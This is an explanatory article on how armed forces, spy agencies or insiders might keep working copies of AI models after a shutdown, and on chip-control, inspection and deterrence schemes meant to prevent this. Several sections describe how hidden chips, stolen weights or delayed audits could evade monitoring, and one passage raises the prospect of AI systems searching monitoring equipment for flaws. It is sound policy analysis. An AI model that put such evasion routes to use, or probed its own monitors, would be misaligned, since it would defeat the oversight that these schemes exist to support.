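# Military and covert copies of advanced AI systems after a shutdown, and the spread of weaponised AI

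## What a shutdown stops and what a copy consists of

Covert retention of AI would occur if an armed force, an intelligence service or a secret group kept a working copy of an advanced AI model after an order or agreement to shut it down. Most such models are large language models, which learn from vast amounts of text and can write, program, analyse documents and carry out long tasks on a computer. Armed forces already use them. According to *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, a briefing for Congress by Harris and Cho, the American company Anthropic stated in June 2024 that it was the first to put frontier models (the most capable of their day) on classified US government networks. Its Claude models have reportedly been used there for intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations.

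Weaponised AI is a model that someone adapts or uses to cause harm in conflict or attack, and proliferation is the spread of such a capability to more states or groups. Both matter to anyone who wants governments to be able to stop AI development if it becomes too dangerous. A shutdown that leaves a working copy in a military data centre may also leave part of the danger. How much remains depends first on what a copy physically is.

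### Weights, checkpoints and the copies that training makes

A finished model is a set of files. Nearly all of their bulk is the weights, the numbers that the model learned in training. During training, a program shows the model a stretch of text, has it predict what comes next, and adjusts the weights slightly to improve the prediction, repeating this for trillions of fragments of text. To run the finished model, which is called inference, a computer loads the weights into memory and calculates an answer from them. Inference does not change the weights, so a copy does not wear out. Anyone who has the weights, the software to run them and suitable chips can run the model without the developer's help. The filters and monitoring that a developer puts around its public service are largely separate programs, so the files can be copied without them.

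The files of a leading open-weight model, whose weights anyone may download, fit on a portable drive small enough for a coat pocket. These models are the best guide to size, because developers of the leading closed models do not publish theirs. The largest of the six models described in *K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, 2026), from a university institute in Abu Dhabi, has about 379 billion weights and takes up 758 gigabytes, or two bytes per weight. Kimi K3, a Chinese model whose weights became public on 26 July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights and was the largest open-weight release of its time, according to *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026). Figures in *Joint Effects of GPU Server Topology, Parallelism, and Congestion Control* (Yuan, Xi and Liu, 2026) put its files at about 1,560 gigabytes. That is only about twice the space for seven times as many weights, because its makers store each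 weight at lower precision. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) uses a round figure of 1 terabyte (1,000 gigabytes) for the top open models.

A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved during training. Training a large model takes thousands of chips weeks or months, and *DataStates-LLM* (2026) explains that hardware failures and software faults are statistically inevitable over such a run. Developers save checkpoints because each failure would otherwise erase days of work. In some cases they save one after every training step.

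Training also creates multiple copies of the weights across machines. A large model does not fit on one chip, so engineers split it into partitions held on different chips. They then run several replicas of this setup, each training on different text, and chips in the same position in different replicas hold the same partition. *MegaScale* (2024), an account of training on more than 10,000 graphics processing units (GPUs, the chips that do most AI work), reports that after a breakdown, one chip in each group with the same partition reads it from storage and broadcasts it to the others. A single chip holds only a fragment that is unusable on its own, but storage and each full replica contain the complete model.

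*K2-Horizon* shows how many complete sets can accumulate. Its developers published 68 checkpoints of the largest model and 380 across the family. They did so for the sake of openness, but a secretive company has the same engineering reasons to save checkpoints. Some of these are nearly as valuable as the finished model, because each stage of training starts from the previous stage's checkpoint and the first stage uses most of the computing. The largest model's final stage, which improved its searching, tool use and instruction following, took 13.3 days. Someone who kept only the last checkpoint before that stage, and who had the developers' hardware and recipe, could therefore finish the model in about two weeks. An order to delete "the model" that named only the final file would not cover these earlier checkpoints.

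### The gap between training and running

The difference in hardware between training a model and running one is central to this subject. Barnett, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, which favours an international halt to frontier development, writes that a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs to train, while a single cluster of a few GPUs can run it. Training on that scale needs very large buildings and a great deal of power, but a running copy may need only one room.

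"A few" is a little low for the very largest models, but not by enough to change the argument. Yuan and colleagues simulated Kimi K3 spread evenly over 32 chips, which works out at 48.75 gigabytes of weights on each. The weights alone would fill at least 20 of Nvidia's H100s, a standard AI chip with 80 gigabytes of memory, and a working system needs further memory for the text it is processing. Even 32 chips is 300 to 3,000 times fewer than Barnett's figures for training.

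Compression further reduces the hardware needed to run a model, with some loss of quality. *React-ing to Grace Hopper 200* (2026) reports a weekend's tests of Kimi K2.5, a model with a trillion weights. A 480-gigabyte version produced 17 tokens (word fragments) a second on a single Nvidia GH200 machine. That is fast enough for one programmer, but an agency that wanted to run thousands of instances at once would need far more hardware, roughly in proportion to their number. The asymmetry is therefore largest for a holder with modest aims.

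Proposals to monitor chips have to set a threshold somewhere in this range. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would forbid clusters of more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities. An H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one H100. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and have 1,280 gigabytes of memory in total, which is enough for the weights of the largest K2-Horizon model but not for Kimi K3 as released. However, the limit applies to computing capacity, not memory. The H200, a later Nvidia chip, has the same computing power as the H100 but 141 gigabytes of memory, so sixteen of them would hold Kimi K3 with room to spare. These figures support Barnett's view that a catastrophically dangerous model could very likely run on a cluster too small for anyone to monitor.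 He adds that the sharp division between training and running a model is a feature of current methods and could blur. It would matter less, for instance, if a model could do AI research by itself, because its holder could then make progress through inference alone.

### Four kinds of shutdown

"Shutdown" can mean at least four different acts, and the copies they reach are not the same.

When a developer withdraws a service, most customers lose access to the model because they never had the weights and only sent requests to computers run by the developer or a cloud company. The developer still has the model. Switching off the public service does not affect a copy installed on a customer's isolated network. Whether the customer can keep using that copy depends on the contract and on who administers the machines. Withdrawal also does not affect anyone who has already downloaded the files of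 an open-weight model.

A government may order its own agencies to stop using a model, as President Trump did with Anthropic's technology on 27 February 2026. Such an order can remove the model from an agency's systems, but the developer keeps the weights and other customers keep using the model. BusinessToday's *Despite Pentagon blacklist, Anthropic expands US government AI deal* reports that in October 2026 Anthropic announced discounted access to Claude for federal agencies in all three branches of government, while the Pentagon still excluded the company.

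Deletion is, in principle, the most complete form of shutdown. A regulator might order a developer to destroy a model, or the developer might decide to do so itself. The developer can delete the final weights, checkpoints, backups and copies on rented servers, but only those it controls and can find. Stolen copies would remain, and an order would cover an armed force's copy only if it also bound that force. Even if everyone complies, nobody yet has a reliable way to prove to an outsider that no copy remains.

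An agreement between states to halt AI development may not affect any existing copy. The draft by Scher and colleagues, built around the United States and China, prohibits training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP (floating-point operations, the arithmetic steps used to measure the size of a training run). Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and the agreement would also restrict research that leads towards superintelligence or undermines inspection. People could still use current models. Barnett would also allow this, because he considers existing models not catastrophically dangerous. If someone trained a catastrophically dangerous model, he would extend monitoring to inference and to small clusters, though he doubts this would be feasible.

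Under such a halt, a military model that predates the agreement would not break any rule by existing. Its holder would breach the agreement by training a successor on undeclared chips or using the model for forbidden research. Whether the copy itself is banned depends on which of the four shutdowns has taken place, though people arguing about "secret copies" often assume that it is.

### Who might hold a copy, and what else they would need

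Weights are useless without chips, electricity and people who can keep the system running. Anyone keeping a secret copy must hide these as well.

An armed force with a lawfully supplied model already has most of this in place. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, describes commercial frontier models on the Pentagon's classified systems and on GenAI.mil, an unclassified platform, with different suppliers and deployment methods on each. A force with the model files on its own servers could go on running them, while one that reaches the model over a link to its supplier has no copy to run. The force with the files would also have cleared staff, guarded buildings and an accepted reason for secrecy. Barnett notes that states may have large numbers of AI chips in sensitive military data centres and may refuse to open these to tracking.

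The armed force would lack the supplier's next model. Vincent quotes Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, who told reporters in September 2026 that the lead among developers changes every month and perhaps every week. At that pace, a frozen copy soon falls behind. It would not fall behind if everyone else respected a halt, because no one would be developing better models. The military value of a retained copy is therefore likely to last longest after a shutdown designed to be as complete as possible.

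An intelligence service with a stolen copy may have a state's chips and power behind it, but it has no supplier to help when something fails. Its engineers would have to work out how to run an unfamiliar design and make any later improvements themselves. The service also has to hide both the theft and its use of the copy. The weights may have left the developer before anyone began to watch for them, as Barnett points out, so surveillance that starts with the shutdown could start too late.

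Insiders at the developer, by contrast, know where the checkpoints are and how to run them, but they lack a place to run the model that does not appear in the company's accounts. Barnett expects that a developer would find it much easier than an outsider to extract weights from secure hardware. A wealthy individual could afford half a million dollars' worth of chips, and sixteen H100s draw about 11 kilowatts at full load before cooling, roughly as much as a home charger for an electric car. Hiding machines on that scale may be easier than keeping the plan secret, since any colleague who helps might talk.

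A non-state group does not need to steal a model if an open-weight one is good enough for its purposes. It can download the files before a shutdown, and no later order will get them back. Its skill, its hardware and the quality of the available open-weight models limit what it can do. *K2-Horizon* ranks its largest model ahead of one commercial GPT-5.6 model on a test of tool use, but names expert-level scientific reasoning as the model's main gap. To obtain a closed frontier model, the group would need a thief, an insider or a friendly state.

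### What is on the public record

No armed force has been publicly confirmed to have secretly kept a frontier model after a safety shutdown. The closest case is the Pentagon's reported use of Claude after its own August deadline to stop. MyJoyOnline's *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told* cites people familiar with the matter who said the department was still using Claude a week before it announced in October 2026 that it had stopped. That case arose from a contract dispute, not a safety shutdown.

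The lack of a known case is weak evidence in either direction, because states have not yet agreed a halt that could be breached, and a copy that stayed secret would leave no public trace. Most of the evidence is therefore indirect, and researchers and planners fall roughly into three groups. Barnett and Scher and colleagues want governments to control chips so that nobody trains a catastrophically dangerous model, because they do not expect anyone to be able to recall the copies. Others think a state should keep a capable model for its armed forces and deter its rivals, since it cannot be sure that they have given up theirs. Their argument has something in common with the Pentagon's insistence that defence software be available for "all lawful purposes". A third group expects dangerous capabilities to spread whatever governments sign, and would focus on defences that still work after that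 happens.

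## The case for controlling chips because copies cannot be controlled

Copying a file leaves the original in place, so the owner of a stolen model may never learn of the theft. A chip is a physical object that someone has to make, ship, house and power. People who want governments to be able to stop AI development would therefore control the chips. In a brief on verification (checking that parties keep an agreement), the United Nations (2025) named computing power as one of the most promising things to check, partly because AI developers cannot do without it.

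Chips are easiest to count at the factory, because few factories make them. Nvidia designs the great majority of AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the advanced processors inside them, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print their finest circuits. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) cites these facts in its reply to the objection that states would cheat. MIRI concedes that China has begun to produce notable AI chips, but still considers production quite feasible to monitor.

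Supporters of chip control disagree about what should happen once the chips are monitored. MIRI's researchers want to halt development before anyone trains a dangerous model. The AI Futures Project, an American non-profit, wants to let development continue while the United States and China inspect each other.

### Training limits and what they leave free

The United States and China would lead the halt as the first members of an executive council, and a technical body beneath it would write and police the detailed rules. The ban on training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP would have ruled out DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025, which took about 3 × 10²⁴. Scher and colleagues set the limit low on purpose. They would prefer to limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training it, whereas inspectors can count operations.

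For training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer would report the run in advance, including the code, the data and an estimate of the compute needed. American and Chinese inspectors at the facility would each have to approve it in writing. The code could use only techniques on an approved list. By default the list would include all the major known techniques, so an unlisted one would be a sign of forbidden research. The international technical body could also ask for checkpoints, including the finished model, but it would then have to guard a growing collection of other people's models.

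Further training of existing models, called post-training, would have a separate limit of 10²³ FLOP. Scher and colleagues reason that many of these models are public, so governments cannot prevent their use but can prevent large modifications. An army that kept a copy could still use up to 10²² FLOP without asking permission. By the usual rule of thumb (six operations per weight for each token of training text), that would train the largest K2-Horizon model on at least 4.4 billion tokens, or some 30,000 books. Adapting a model to cyber operations or the analysis of targets could well take no more than that. The draft is concerned with superintelligence, which it defines as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, and many useful weapons require far less capable AI.

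### Gathering the chips where inspectors can reach them

Thresholds are of little use unless inspectors know where the chips are. Each party would have 120 days to find every cluster above the limit of 16 H100-equivalents, move it into a declared facility and submit a register of locations, quantities and serial numbers. It would update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Broken chips would count as working until the technical body certified their destruction. The rule would apply to every such cluster in a party's jurisdiction, with no exemption for armed forces.

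Owners must declare any cluster that exceeds either the computing capacity or the combined memory of sixteen H100s. Sixteen H200s would have to be declared because of their memory, even though their computing capacity is within the limit. Because of the memory limit, nobody could lawfully run Kimi K3 as released on an undeclared cluster, though a compressed version might fit. Training a model on so few chips is much harder than running one, because sixteen H100s at full speed would need about two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP.

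MIRI suggests monitoring new chips before they leave the factory, using cameras on production lines and spot checks in which inspectors count components at each stage. If no new chips are diverted, any hidden stock should shrink as its chips wear out, though MIRI knows of no good estimate of how long that takes.

Some existing chips would escape the search. MIRI's reply offers a guess of between 10,000 and 500,000 H100-equivalents and says this is probably too few to be a major concern. But even 10,000 H100s working together at full speed would complete a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in about 28 hours, so a government could break the central limit within days if it could gather and power the chips unnoticed. It would still risk discovery, and a run of that size would probably not produce a dangerous model with the methods of 2025, though this second protection would last only as long as methods did not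 improve much.

### Why the halt must also limit research

Developers keep finding ways to reach the same ability with less computing. Scher and colleagues put the saving at a factor of three each year, and Barnett cites estimates from three to sixty. If training a model takes 10,000 chips today, sixteen chips could train it in the same time after about six years at the slower rate, or about nineteen months at the faster one. Inspectors could hardly watch every cluster of that size. Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the necessary computing about sevenfold by itself.

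Chip controls slow this research less than one might expect. MIRI describes early evidence that researchers developed about two-thirds of recent algorithmic innovations with less computing capacity than sixteen H100s. The list of approved techniques partly addresses this problem. Many ideas need a large trial before a developer can rely on them, and nobody could run such a trial on declared chips without showing inspectors the code, although a state with enough hidden chips could use those instead.

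The rest of the halt depends on monitoring people. The leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, and MIRI's author guesses that algorithmic progress would fall to about a third of its current rate if the top 500 researchers stopped frontier work. Auditors could work inside the companies, much as two Nuclear Regulatory Commission inspectors are based at each American nuclear power plant. Barnett adds that a government would struggle to recruit leading researchers into a secret programme unnoticed, although it might refuse inspectors access to classified research, as it might to a military data centre.

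The restriction on research is the least finished part of the proposal. MIRI admits that it has no good definition of what it wants to restrict and has not settled on a way to verify the restriction. Its plan also assumes that people do most of the research, and interviews would be much less useful if AI systems did it instead.

### How a dangerous model would change the task

The halt would let existing models keep running, partly to reduce political opposition from businesses that already use them. But this depends on the judgement that no existing model is catastrophically dangerous. Barnett uses that term broadly, to cover any model that can cause a catastrophe directly, substantially help to build a model that can, or be modified to do either.

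If a developer trained such a model, inspectors would have to monitor inference as well, even on small clusters. They could try to detect forbidden work, such as the design of biological weapons, or confirm that each machine ran only approved models.

Hidden chips are a much larger problem when the aim is to keep a particular model out of use than when it is to prevent large training runs. At 32 chips each, 10,000 hidden chips could run about 300 separate copies of a model as large as Kimi K3, so a stock that might be tolerable under a training ban would be far too big. This is a good reason to act before the model exists.

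Barnett thinks governments may be losing the chance to control chips. He lists fifteen ways they could lose the option of restraint and sorts them by how hard they would be to reverse. A later government could reverse a state's refusal to accept inspection. The wide spread of untracked chips would be difficult to reverse, and better algorithms or the creation or release of a dangerous model would be almost impossible to reverse. Because he sees no reliable warning sign before restraint becomes impossible, he wants governments to start tracking chips and developing monitoring devices now, even if they never impose a halt.

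The weak point is the judgement that existing models are not yet dangerous. Barnett's definition of a dangerous model includes one that could substantially speed up the creation of a dangerous successor, and he accepts that nobody knows how to measure this properly. A classified military version would be even harder to assess, since its owner would be unlikely to let outsiders test it. If the judgement is wrong, or becomes wrong before governments sign an agreement, the halt would begin with a dangerous model already in circulation, which is the situation its drafters most want to avoid.

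### Plan A: continued development under mutual inspection

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario from a team of forecasters under Daniel Kokotajlo, assumes that stronger models will come and proposes controlling where they run. In Plan A, its central proposal, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The project recommends this course but does not predict it. Timewell, a Japanese website, gives the scenario's subtitle as "The least bad plan we currently know of" and its release date as 9 July 2026.

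One of the plan's contributors explains the design in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). Under the plan, the United States and China first take joint control of the supply of new chips, then search for existing ones. Most of these are in data centres that use whole power plants' worth of electricity, and sales records should lead to many of the others. The project estimates that the search would find 98.5 per cent of existing chips. Both countries then move their chips into licensed data centres, or "whitesites", where each side's auditors can install and check monitoring equipment.

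Some of that equipment does not exist yet, and the project expects it to take one or two years to prepare. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising an interview with Kokotajlo, put the cost of the initial hardware in the single-digit billions and the later cost at perhaps 0.1 to 1 per cent of the cost of each new data centre. Once monitoring works, companies would keep training better models under a capability limit that both governments raise together. In the mid-2030s they would pause at models about as able as the most gifted people and use them for roughly a decade of safety research.

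Plan A assumes that a cheating government hides the remaining 1.5 per cent of its chips and trains the most dangerous military AI it can. Astral Codex Ten reports the project's calculation that this would take more than a decade to produce a decisive advantage. That figure depends heavily on what the hidden team can copy from others. A better training method, unlike a data centre, can be copied as easily as a file, and it would make each of the team's chips more productive. Plan A therefore has most progress come from adding chips, while governments deliberately hold back progress in algorithms.

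Critics in the AI Futures Project's online discussion doubt that the plan does enough to hold back new discoveries, because it also requires companies to publish their research. One commenter wanted penalties for passing on discoveries. Someone replied that this would have some benefit, but that limits on speech would make it harder for the public to judge the risks. The first commenter also suggested stationing American and Chinese officials in each other's laboratories. Another participant objected that both governments would then learn of any extremely efficient method and could use it in secret. Secrecy might keep the method from weaker groups, but it would do little to stop the two states best able to run a covert project from using it.

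The two plans also expose governments to different risks from copied models. Plan A would keep its strongest models inside guarded sites. Astral Codex Ten describes searches for USB drives, as well as network links so slow that sending the weights out would take decades. A 1-terabyte model would take twenty years to send at only about 1.6 kilobytes a second, roughly the rate at which a model writes text for twenty people at once. The claim presumably depends on much larger models, or on sites that send out very little. If one copy escaped, the hidden 1.5 per cent of chips could run it, and by Barnett's definition a model that good at AI research would be catastrophically dangerous.

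A halt avoids creating that model, but it keeps older retained copies militarily useful for longer. Under Plan A, those copies would be out of date within a few years.

### What inspectors could check with today's chips

Under either plan, inspectors have to confirm that declared chips do only what their owners report, and that no large undeclared site exists. The first job is easier because inspectors know where to go, but current chips are of little help. Scher and colleagues point out that remote checks are at an early stage and that an owner could decline to update a chip's built-in software. For now, they see no feasible alternative to gathering chips in declared facilities, other than destroying them. Barnett proposes that governments require the next generation of chips to include location tracking and to stop working unless their location can be verified.

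The crudest check is for inspectors to have the chips switched off and confirm that they draw no power. This needs no new technology, but nobody can use the chips while they are off. The most sophisticated check would have each chip classify its own workload, so that ordinary business could continue, but MIRI expects this to take years to develop and secure.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a tap on every cable that carries information between a cluster and the outside world. Each tap calculates a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the data. An auditor can later pick a stretch of traffic and demand the original data, which goes to a facility that can check it while protecting its contents. If the owner has changed the record, the fingerprints will not match. Because the taps sit on the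 cables, the method should in principle work with existing chips, but it would reveal nothing about a site that its owner had never declared.

Resident inspectors, interviews and protected channels for whistleblowers can supplement the devices. A technician who reports a hidden cable to inspectors could expose a fraud that the taps missed.

### How much trust the parties would still need

Astral Codex Ten describes Plan A as "trustless", meaning that each side should benefit even if it expects the other to cheat as hard as it can. Each side would still have to rely on an initial inventory, access for inspectors, and equipment that its rival might have tampered with.

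Smuggling already makes the inventory hard to complete. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled into China through 2025, about a third of the country's computing. Plan A's target would leave at most 1.5 per cent of the total unaccounted for, or about 30,000 H100-equivalents on those figures. Even if China declared every lawful chip, inspectors would have to find some 95 per cent of the smuggled ones. This may be possible, since smuggled chips can sit in large buildings that use a lot of electricity. Rodriguez and Cox report that about 99 per cent of AI computing is in large data centres that owners could declare. But owners may choose not to declare them, and sellers' records may not show where the chips went.

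Inspectors' access to sites depends on politics. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, the executive council approves challenge inspections, which are visits to suspected sites, and its proactive decisions require consensus. On a plain reading of that article, the United States or China could block a visit to its own territory. The draft partly addresses this by letting each power use its own satellites and intelligence services, so neither would depend entirely on the joint body. Access to military sites remains the hardest to secure. Barnett notes that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive monitoring of nuclear sites under the START treaties despite deep distrust. He does not expect leaders to accept the equivalent for AI today, but thinks they might if the alternative were a race to catastrophe.

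Even honest inspectors could detect cheating too late. Plan A relies partly on the threat that each side could destroy the other's computing if it cheated. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* objects that a delay of several days might let the cheating side finish a rapid burst of AI progress, or copy the weights and methods elsewhere before losing its data centres. Millions of expert-level AI systems could also search the monitoring equipment for flaws, so Forethought would require AI systems worldwide to have safeguards that block such searches. The taps that Cankaya and colleagues propose answer part of the objection, because the two sides need not trust the same processor, but auditors would still face a delay because they request the data after the event. Delay matters less under a halt, because no one would lawfully have models strong enough to set off such rapid progress.

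Detecting a breach is also of limited use if the parties have not agreed how to respond. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* welcomes the plan's openness about how companies train models but calls it only half a deal, because it explains at length how governments would see each other's computing but gives no procedures for making decisions. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, grants that data centres and chip factories are easier to observe than software development. But he worries that deliberately vulnerable data centres would tempt a government to strike first, or to destroy them during a false alarm. He sees more room for limited steps such as crisis hotlines and managed access to declared civilian clusters, though these steps would leave military clusters closed.

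Better technology can reduce some of these problems. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) observe that states' ability to reach an agreement may depend on their ability to verify it, and argue that research now would lower the cost and security risk of verification. They are much less hopeful about weapons, and expect severe political obstacles to any detailed regulation of AI in mobile military devices. Under the proposed halt, a model retained on a warship's own computers would also escape routine inspection, as long as the cluster stayed within the limit of sixteen H100-equivalents.

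## The case for keeping a military copy and deterring rivals

If inspectors cannot see inside a warship or a classified data centre, a government may decide that keeping a capable model is safer than trusting that its rivals have given theirs up. No government has published an argument for keeping a model in defiance of a safety shutdown, but American officials have defended most of the steps in such an argument in other contexts, chiefly the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic.

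### Why a government might keep a copy

The argument officials make most openly is that armed forces should not need a supplier's permission for lawful work. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, told Anthropic's chief executive in February 2026 that Raytheon does not dictate how the military uses the missiles it makes, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. military wants AI dominance, but feuds and China may thwart it*. Emil Michael instead told Vincent and other reporters that the Pentagon had made a mistake by relying on a single model and should have several suppliers. A Pentagon official told The New York Times, whose report the Inquirer republished, that the department had recently integrated a version of Google's Gemini within four days of its commercial release. A force that can switch that quickly has little need to keep an old model. But a shutdown on safety grounds would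 probably bind every supplier at once, so having several would not help.

The missile comparison is an argument against giving a company a veto over government policy. It does not apply when the government itself has ordered the shutdown or signed a treaty requiring it, because running the model would then no longer be lawful use.

A second argument treats the copy as insurance against a rival who cheats. No official is on record making this argument about a model that should have been deleted, so this paragraph reconstructs it from remarks on related issues. When more than 1,300 AI workers called for the United States to slow development, people inside the Trump administration replied "What about China?" because they feared losing a lead that they put at about six months. A recently departed senior official said that shutting down the use of Mythos, an Anthropic model with an unusual ability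 to find and exploit software flaws, would have amounted to "unilateral disarmament". *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) also describes rivals driven by fear of each other's secret work, although its subject is the race to build new models. The argument for keeping a copy would be that a state that deletes on schedule cannot check that its rival has done the same, and that it can always delete later, whereas replacing a deleted model could take months and thousands of chips.

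Defenders may also want the model for their own tests. Senior officials at the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign networks and helps protect American ones, argued that without Mythos they would find it far harder to patch the Pentagon's systems. They were defending the use of a current product, and extending their argument to keeping a banned one is again a reconstruction. The extended argument is that if a thief may have the weights, defenders need the same system to learn what the thief could do with it. Governments have defended keeping stocks of smallpox virus on similar grounds.

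This last argument is stronger for software flaws than for pathogens. If one copy of a model can find a flaw in a program, another copy probably can too, so a defender who finds it first can fix it. But learning that a model can help design a pathogen does not produce a vaccine. Defenders also would not need to hide anything under the halt that Scher and colleagues propose, because it keeps current applications available. They would need an exemption only if they were ordered to delete their models.

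A rival would also have trouble believing that the copy was for defence, because the same files and machines can be used to probe foreign networks. The Inquirer reports that the NSA has used Mythos both to test American military networks and to look for weaknesses in those of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran.

### A supervised project to estimate what a secret one could do

Once open development stops, states that obey a halt also lose their best guide to what a hidden project could achieve, and their estimates get worse every year. One suggested remedy is a "shadow" project, in which international authorities would run a closely supervised development effort, using only as many chips as they thought a cheat might have, and see how far it got.

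The MIRI researcher who answered the charge that states would cheat is undecided about this. Sometimes the researcher sees the idea as risking disaster in pursuit of a threat that may not exist, and sometimes as ordinary security practice, like paying people to attack your own network. The researcher reasons that if international oversight could make developing superintelligence safe, governments could supervise all development that way and would not need a halt. The researcher thinks that approach carries too high a risk of losing control of the AI, but also dislikes being in the dark for decades, and leaves the decision to whoever negotiates the agreement.

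The doubts look justified. MIRI's guess is that there could be 10,000 to 500,000 hidden H100-equivalents. Running at full speed for a year, that many chips could perform about 3 × 10²⁶ to 1.6 × 10²⁸ FLOP, roughly 300 to 16,000 times the draft agreement's limit on a training run. Imitating the covert project faithfully would therefore break the halt's central rule, and might produce the weights that the halt exists to prevent. The authorities could instead use only existing models to attack test systems, which would be much safer, but they would learn little about what a cheat could build next.

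### When keeping a copy becomes the best reply

Suppose that two states, A and B, have agreed to delete a model, and that each decides in secret whether to do it. If both delete, each scores zero. A state that keeps a copy loses 4 through upkeep, the risk of accident or theft, and the chance of discovery. If only one state keeps a copy, it gains an advantage of 2, for a net score of −2, and the state that deleted loses 10. If both keep copies, suppose for now that the copies cancel out and each state loses only the 4. The numbers are illustrative, and the first in each cell is A's score.

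| | B deletes | B keeps |
|---|---|---|
| A deletes | 0, 0 | −10, −2 |
| A keeps | −2, −10 | −4, −4 |

If A is certain that B will delete, A should delete too, because 0 is better than −2. If A is certain that B will keep its copy, A should also keep one, because −4 is better than −10. Once both states have deleted or both have kept their copies, neither gains by switching alone, though both prefer mutual deletion. If A thinks B will cheat with probability *p*, keeping gives A an average of −4*p* − 2(1 − *p*) and deleting gives −10*p*. Keeping is better once *p* exceeds one quarter, so A can have reason to keep a copy even if it thinks B will probably delete. B, in turn, may keep a copy because it expects A to be suspicious.

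If sole possession is worth 5 instead of 2, a lone keeper ends at +1. Each state then does better by keeping its copy, whatever its rival does, so both finish at −4 when they could have had 0. Researchers at the think tank RAND find that such a prisoner's dilemma could arise between the United States and China in the race towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people across most kinds of mental work. For a retained copy, the higher value of sole possession is most plausible after a thorough halt, when nobody else is allowed to build anything better.

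Inspection can make each state less suspicious of the other and raise the expected penalty for cheating. In the version where sole possession is worth 2, if that penalty raises the burden of keeping a copy from 4 to 8, A should keep one only if it thinks B is more than 75 per cent likely to cheat.

The insurance argument is weakest where it assumes that one copy cancels another. Suppose A's copy prevents only 30 per cent of the harm from B's. If both keep copies, A loses 4 from keeping its own and 7 from B's, a total of 11. If A deletes its copy and B does not, A loses only 10. With these figures, A's copy must prevent more than 40 per cent of the harm to be worth keeping. A copy used to find and patch software flaws might do that, but a copy probably would not prevent that much of the harm from a biological weapon, and the state would then do better to delete it.

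Secrecy also limits what the copy can do. A can keep the copy secret as insurance, but to deter B it has to reveal at least something about it. If A announces the copy, it admits the breach and removes any doubt in B's mind about whether A cheats.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

The best-known proposal for this kind of deterrence comes from Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI. They expect the great powers to keep developing AI, including for their armed forces, and ask what would stop one of them from dominating the rest with superintelligence, by which they mean AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. They do not recommend secretly keeping a banned model.

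Their answer is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), under which a state that bids aggressively for sole control of superintelligence should expect its rivals to sabotage the project before it succeeds. The name recalls mutual assured destruction, under which nuclear powers deter an attack by threatening to retaliate, but MAIM relies on pre-emption. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, compare it to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. Their main example of a trigger is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do all the research needed to build their successors, without human help.

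Rivals would escalate in steps, each of which would give the other side a chance to back down. They would begin by spying on a project, then sabotage it covertly, for example by tampering with a training run. They would then move to open cyberattacks on data centres or their power supply, physical strikes on the data centres, and finally hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. To keep the arrangement stable, Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to tell one another in advance what would provoke them and to build data centres far from cities, so that a strike would kill fewer people. Governments would also avoid fortifying their projects in ways that a rival might read as preparation for a bid for dominance. In time, inspections would replace some of the espionage.

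Hendrycks and colleagues rely on denial rather than deterrence to deal with terrorists and other rogue actors. They argue that widely available AI that can do the work of hackers and virologists would make it easier for such groups to cause a catastrophe, so governments should prevent them from getting advanced chips and the weights of capable models.

The two policies conflict over security. Delaney writes in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence* that a supporter of MAIM might want developers to stop short of "cybersecurity level 5", a standard meant to withstand the most capable states, so that rivals can see into each other's projects and disrupt them. Khoja has suggested, in a comment on a critical essay, that stealing a rival's weights is arguably a maiming attack, since it narrows the gap between the two sides. But each theft also creates another copy of the weights that somebody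 else might steal. It is hard to believe that a developer could set security precisely enough to keep out criminal gangs while still letting in foreign intelligence services.

### Sabotage against a copy on a few chips

Hendrycks and Khoja are confident that sabotage would work because the target is so large. Frontier development needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres too big and too hot to put underground easily. A retained copy would be harder to sabotage because it may need only one room. A saboteur would have to find that room, and destroying everything in it would not destroy the model if the owner had a backup elsewhere.

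Even large AI projects can recover from sabotage. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) points out that developers who discover tampering can return to the last good version of a model. It adds that Stuxnet, the computer worm that wrecked centrifuges in Iran, probably affected only 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have reached. An attack on AI chips would have to work on more varied hardware in more places, and the owners could stop it spreading by switching off the power.

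Sabotage might prevent a small copy from turning into something worse. Hendrycks describes the red line as thousands of AIs doing fully automated research, and running that many takes far more chips than fit in a room. A government that gathered those chips would give its rivals a target again. This protection would weaken if better methods let a smaller cluster do the same work. Khoja suggests that states could then agree to keep their chips concentrated to stay vulnerable to one another. Some might, but a state that is already hiding a copy seems unlikely to agree.

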